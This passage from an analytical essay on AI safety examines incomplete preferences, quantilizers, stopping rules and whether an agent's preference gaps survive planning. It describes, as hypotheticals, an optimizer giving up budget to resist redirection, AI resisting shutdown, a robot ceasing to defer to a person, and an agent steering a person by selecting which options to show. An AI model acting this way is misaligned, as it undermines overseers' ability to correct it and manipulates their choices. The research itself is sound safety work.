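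Blocking becomes more likely as the number of values grows. Suppose the status quo is better than 90 percent of the options on each of five independent values. A random option then has a one in 100,000 chance of improving on all five. Finding a permitted change takes a lot of search, so only strong optimization can achieve anything under this rule.

The status quo is also unclear when inaction has consequences. If (0.45R, 0.45R) would decline to (0.3R, 0.3R) without intervention, either could be the baseline. (R, 0) fails at w = 0.4 when compared with the present state, but passes at every weight when compared with the expected one. The choice of baseline can therefore decide whether the rule permits (R, 0), the outcome it was supposed to prevent.

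### Quantilizers

All these rules change which outcome a thorough search selects. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) instead proposed the quantilizer, which searches less thoroughly (summarized in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). It starts with a base distribution over actions, for example how likely a person is to take each one. It then ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one of these at random in proportion to the base probabilities.

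Each action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as it was before, and every other action becomes impossible. So no action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q. If c(z) is the cost of action z, and costs are never negative, then

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average cost under the base distribution.

A quantilizer that uses the top 10 percent can therefore do at most ten times as much harm, on average, as the base distribution. This holds for every possible kind of harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. Such a strategy can't make any action more than ten times as likely as the base distribution does, so it achieves the highest expected utility by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring actions.

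Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An action can be selected only if it is among the n draws, so the probability of selecting it is at most n times its base probability.

A quantilizer limits how good the result can be. If utility follows a normal distribution under the base, the top 10 percent average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1 percent 2.67, and the top 0.1 percent 3.37. Each step adds less than one standard deviation but multiplies the maximum expected harm by ten. If people would cause a disaster in one choice out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 that samples from their choices might cause one in a thousand.

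In the two-goods example, let the base distribution be uniform over the feasible outcomes and let the quantilizer score them with w = 0.55. The table compares the quantilizer with the other rules on the straight budget. The figures for random rules are averages.

| Rule | Value at w = 0.4 | Value at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the score with w = 0.55 | 0.40R | 0.60R |
| Random point on the budget line | 0.50R | 0.50R |
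| Maximin | 0.50R | 0.50R |
| Unanimous improvement on (0.45R, 0.45R), then w = 0.55 | 0.45R | 0.55R |
| Quantilizer with w = 0.55, top 10% | 0.43R | 0.52R |
| Quantilizer with w = 0.55, top 1% | 0.41R | 0.58R |

The quantilizers do slightly better than the maximizer at w = 0.4, but they don't remove the tie-break. When q is below 1/22, two quantilizers with weights 0.45 and 0.55 never choose the same outcome, because each draws only from its own half of the feasible set.

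The guarantee also gives little protection against this kind of loss. *When to use quantilization* describes the original setting as one where the hidden part of an action's value is never positive. Here, the value at w = 0.4 differs from the score by 0.15(y − x), which can be positive or negative. Subtracting a constant turns this difference into a cost between 0 and 0.3R, with an average of 0.15R under the base distribution. For the top 10 percent, the bound is then 1.5R, five times the highest possible cost. The bound is useful for disasters that are very rare under the base distribution, but a bad tie-break usually causes a moderate loss that is already common among ordinary options.

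Quantilizers do help with things that every function leaves out. Suppose the limit is x + y + z ≤ R, and no admissible function includes z. Maximin allocates nothing to z, and neither does any completion or a random choice among options undominated by these functions. The quantilizer that uses the top 10 percent keeps 0.07R of z on average, compared with 0.25R in the base distribution. So a compromise reduces the harm from an arbitrary weight, while weaker optimization reduces the harm from an omission. The benefit of weaker optimization fits the proof by Marklund and colleagues that some positive level of optimization pressure is safe even when people have said very little about their values.

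MIRI notes that the method depends heavily on the base distribution, and that ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster happens only if an agent takes an unusual action ten times in a row. A person who takes it 5 percent of the time, independently each time, would cause the disaster about once in ten trillion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could take it half the time, and would cause the disaster about once in a thousand attempts. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions, generalizing repeated games with independent costs, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy.

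An agent with modest aims might also build a maximizer to achieve them. MIRI argues that a quantilizer won't do this if building a maximizer is rare under the base distribution. But nobody seems to know how to train a quantilizer. In a discussion published by Forethought, someone who helped develop a proposal for risk-averse AI systems calls this an open problem.

### Asking people and knowing when to stop

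An agent could also ask people whenever the ordering does not rank its options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* studies a robot that can carry out a proposal, do nothing, or let a person decide. Given the choice, the person accepts the proposal only if it is better than the status quo.

Forcing a person to compare every pair of options during training can make the robot stop asking her to decide. Suppose the robot is certain that its proposal is worth 5 and the status quo 4, and it concludes from her inconsistent answers that she picks the worse option one time in ten. Letting her decide is then worth 4.9 on average, less than the 5 it expects from its proposal, so it acts without asking. The paper proves that if she is rational and can report that options are incomparable, letting her decide is never a dominated choice. But if asking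 lowers the payoff even slightly, a robot that is certain of her values never asks, even when she is rational.

The result applies only when one action is better than the others by every utility function. In all other cases, the robot remains undecided and does nothing, which preserves the status quo and carries the same risk of paralysis as the unanimity rule.

If the person's values don't rank the options, her answer is a decision rather than a report of what she already valued, though she does make it herself. But she can choose only from what the agent shows her. Offered (R, 0) and (0.9R, 0.05R), she would correctly choose (R, 0), because it is better at every admissible weight. An agent could therefore steer her to (R, 0) by showing her this pair and leaving out the rest of the budget line.

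Neth considers two ways of correcting an optimizer while it runs. The first is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an optimizer reaches the true optimum if, at each point, its proxy tracks the features that give the most and the least value per unit of cost, while everything else stays constant. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility. If we could do that, we would hardly need a proxy. The proof also relies on the compactness condition that Neth rejects.

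Partial values add another difficulty, because the feature that adds more value may differ between admissible functions. On the straight budget line, the method leads the optimizer to buy more of the second good if w = 0.4 and more of the first if w = 0.6. The method works better on the quarter-circle budget, where all the admissible functions give the same direction until the optimizer reaches the stretch of the edge between (0.55R, 0.83R) and (0.83R, 0.55R). Within that stretch the directions differ again, though a wrong choice loses at most 7.7 percent. Changing the weight repeatedly there could also lead the optimizer through a series of trades that leaves it with less of both goods.

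Neth also suggests "chill optimization", which means using the best available proxy, stopping when things start to get worse, looking for a better proxy, and repeating. This requires only a general sense of whether life is improving, not a measurement of true utility. But Neth warns that the effects may be delayed, that a natural disaster may make things worse while the optimizer is helping, and that an AI system may resist being switched off.

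With partial values, it isn't clear what "worse" means. As an optimizer with w = 0.55 moves along the budget line towards (R, 0), the ordering never ranks a new outcome below an earlier one, so a stopping rule based on the ordering never takes effect. A rule that stops the optimizer as soon as any admissible function declines, much like the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, stops it when it reaches the line. The tie-break then can't push it to the end of the line, but where it first meets the line still depends on its path.

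### The nearest complete ranking

If some completion is unavoidable, a less arbitrary one might be Nishimura and Ok's nearest complete ranking, the ranking whose choices differ least from those of the original ordering across all possible menus. They prove that this ranking is always a completion of the original ordering.

This is a principled answer to the question of which ranking best reproduces people's choices overall. But a strong optimizer mostly chooses from one menu, the whole feasible set. Twenty options form 1,048,575 possible menus, and the full set is only one of them, so a ranking can match the ordering closely on most menus and still lead to a poor choice from the full set.

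The method also doesn't always give a single answer. In one of their examples, option *a* is better than several inferior options, and the ordering doesn't rank option *x* against *a* or the inferior options. Let *a* be a good legal career, the inferior options worse legal jobs, and *x* a career in music. With two worse legal jobs, there are two nearest rankings. One puts music joint first with the good legal career, and the other puts it joint last with the worse jobs. With three or more worse jobs, only the second ranking remains, so adding a worse legal job can lower music's position even though nobody has learned anything new about music.

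On a grid of two goods that the ordering never trades off against each other, the nearest ranking adds up the two amounts. If the goods have equal prices, this ties all the points on the budget line, which is where the optimizer ends up, so it needs another tie-break. If the second good is 10 percent cheaper, the optimizer buys only that good. One admissible function for this ordering values only the first good, so it gives that outcome no value. The nearest ranking therefore makes the choice of completion less arbitrary, but a small difference in price can still send the optimizer to an extreme.

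### Whether the gaps would last

An agent might also lose its gaps as it learns to plan. A common defence of completeness and the other axioms of rational choice is that agents who violate them do worse by their own standards. If a capable agent would therefore remove its gaps, developers can't rely on them. Completeness doesn't make a system safe either, because, as Neth points out, an AI system could obey every axiom and still kill everyone.

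John Wentworth and David Lorell treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which each member has a complete ranking. They argue that if the members can make agreements in advance, they will trade with each other, and the committee will start to behave as if it had a single ranking.

The two-goods example shows how this could happen. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two offers an agent gets. After heads, it can give up one unit of the second good for 1.4 units of the first. After tails, it can give up one unit of the first for 1.4 units of the second. The ordering doesn't rank either trade against refusing it, so an agent that keeps what it has unless a change is clearly better will refuse both. But before the coin lands, planning to accept either offer gains 0.2 on average at every admissible weight, so the plan to refuse both is dominated. An agent that commits to accepting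 either offer behaves exactly like one with a complete ranking and w = 0.5.

Sami Petersen disputes the conclusion in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen argues that Wentworth and Lorell assume the agent looks only one step ahead and stays with a default unless it prefers something else. Petersen proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which the agent compares whole plans. It may pick any plan that is acceptable by its present preferences, as long as no other such plan was strictly better at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule can plan ahead, even under uncertainty, without following a dominated plan.

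In the example, the rule excludes only the dominated plan of refusing both offers. The agent may accept both, accept only the offer after heads, or accept only the offer after tails. Accepting only after heads gains 0.22 on average at w = 0.6 and loses 0.02 at w = 0.4, so it is neither better nor worse than accepting both. The agent's preferences still don't determine which of these three plans it chooses.

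Wentworth replied in the discussion of Petersen's article that this "just frontloads all the trammelling", where trammelling means the gradual loss of an agent's gaps. Once the agent picks a plan, it acts as if it had a complete ranking that favours that plan. In the example, each of the three permitted plans is the best at some admissible weight. Petersen answered that predictable behaviour is different from a preference. A mule that can't compare hay with water may walk towards the hay, and we can then predict where it will end up, but if we offered it the same choice again, it might go to the water.

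This disagreement is partly about which question matters. Petersen asks what the agent's preferences allow, while Wentworth asks what the agent will do. Wentworth's question matters more for the argument about extreme outcomes, because an agent that arbitrarily picks the plan leading to (R, 0) and carries it out produces the same result as an optimizer with w = 0.55.

Gaps can also shrink when an agent encounters options it didn't foresee. Suppose it gets the same offers as the retrained optimizer did earlier. It turns down (7.5, 3.5) in favour of (3, 7), and is then unexpectedly offered (7, 3). An extended version of Petersen's rule forbids taking an option that is worse than one the agent knew it could have had, so the agent has to keep (3, 7), which prevents the loss but also fills one gap.

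Petersen proves limits on this loss of freedom, assuming that chance plays no part in the decisions. If the agent discovers new choices but no new outcomes, it loses none of its freedom. If it discovers new outcomes and its preferences are transitive, it can still choose freely among mutually unranked options that no other outcome dominates, such as the ends of the budget line.

A further result applies when outcomes can be divided into separate classes, where the agent can compare any two outcomes within a class but none across classes. It guarantees at least as many freely chosen outcomes as there are classes. Human values rarely meet this condition. In the two-goods example, every outcome is comparable with (0, 0), so they would all have to be in the same class, but some of them are not comparable with each other. The same is true of any values on which some outcome is worse than all the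 others.

Even where gaps last, they may not make an agent easy to redirect. Petersen developed the rule partly to support a proposal by Elliott Thornley, who wants AI systems to have gaps between outcomes that differ in when people shut the system down. The hope is that such a system has no reason to press the shutdown button or to stop others from pressing it. In the two-goods example, suppose an agent is heading for (R, 0) and people want to redirect it to (0, R). An optimizer with w = 0.55 would give up as much as 18 percent of its budget to prevent this. An agent with gaps doesn't rank (0, R) against what would remain of (R, 0) after it gave up any amount less than a third of the budget. It therefore has no reason to give up such an amount to prevent the change, but its preferences also allow it to. Petersen acknowledges that gaps alone are not enough, and that Thornley adds further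 requirements to settle how the agent acts. At the time of the discussion, Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent would behave under those requirements and Dynamic Strong Maximality together.
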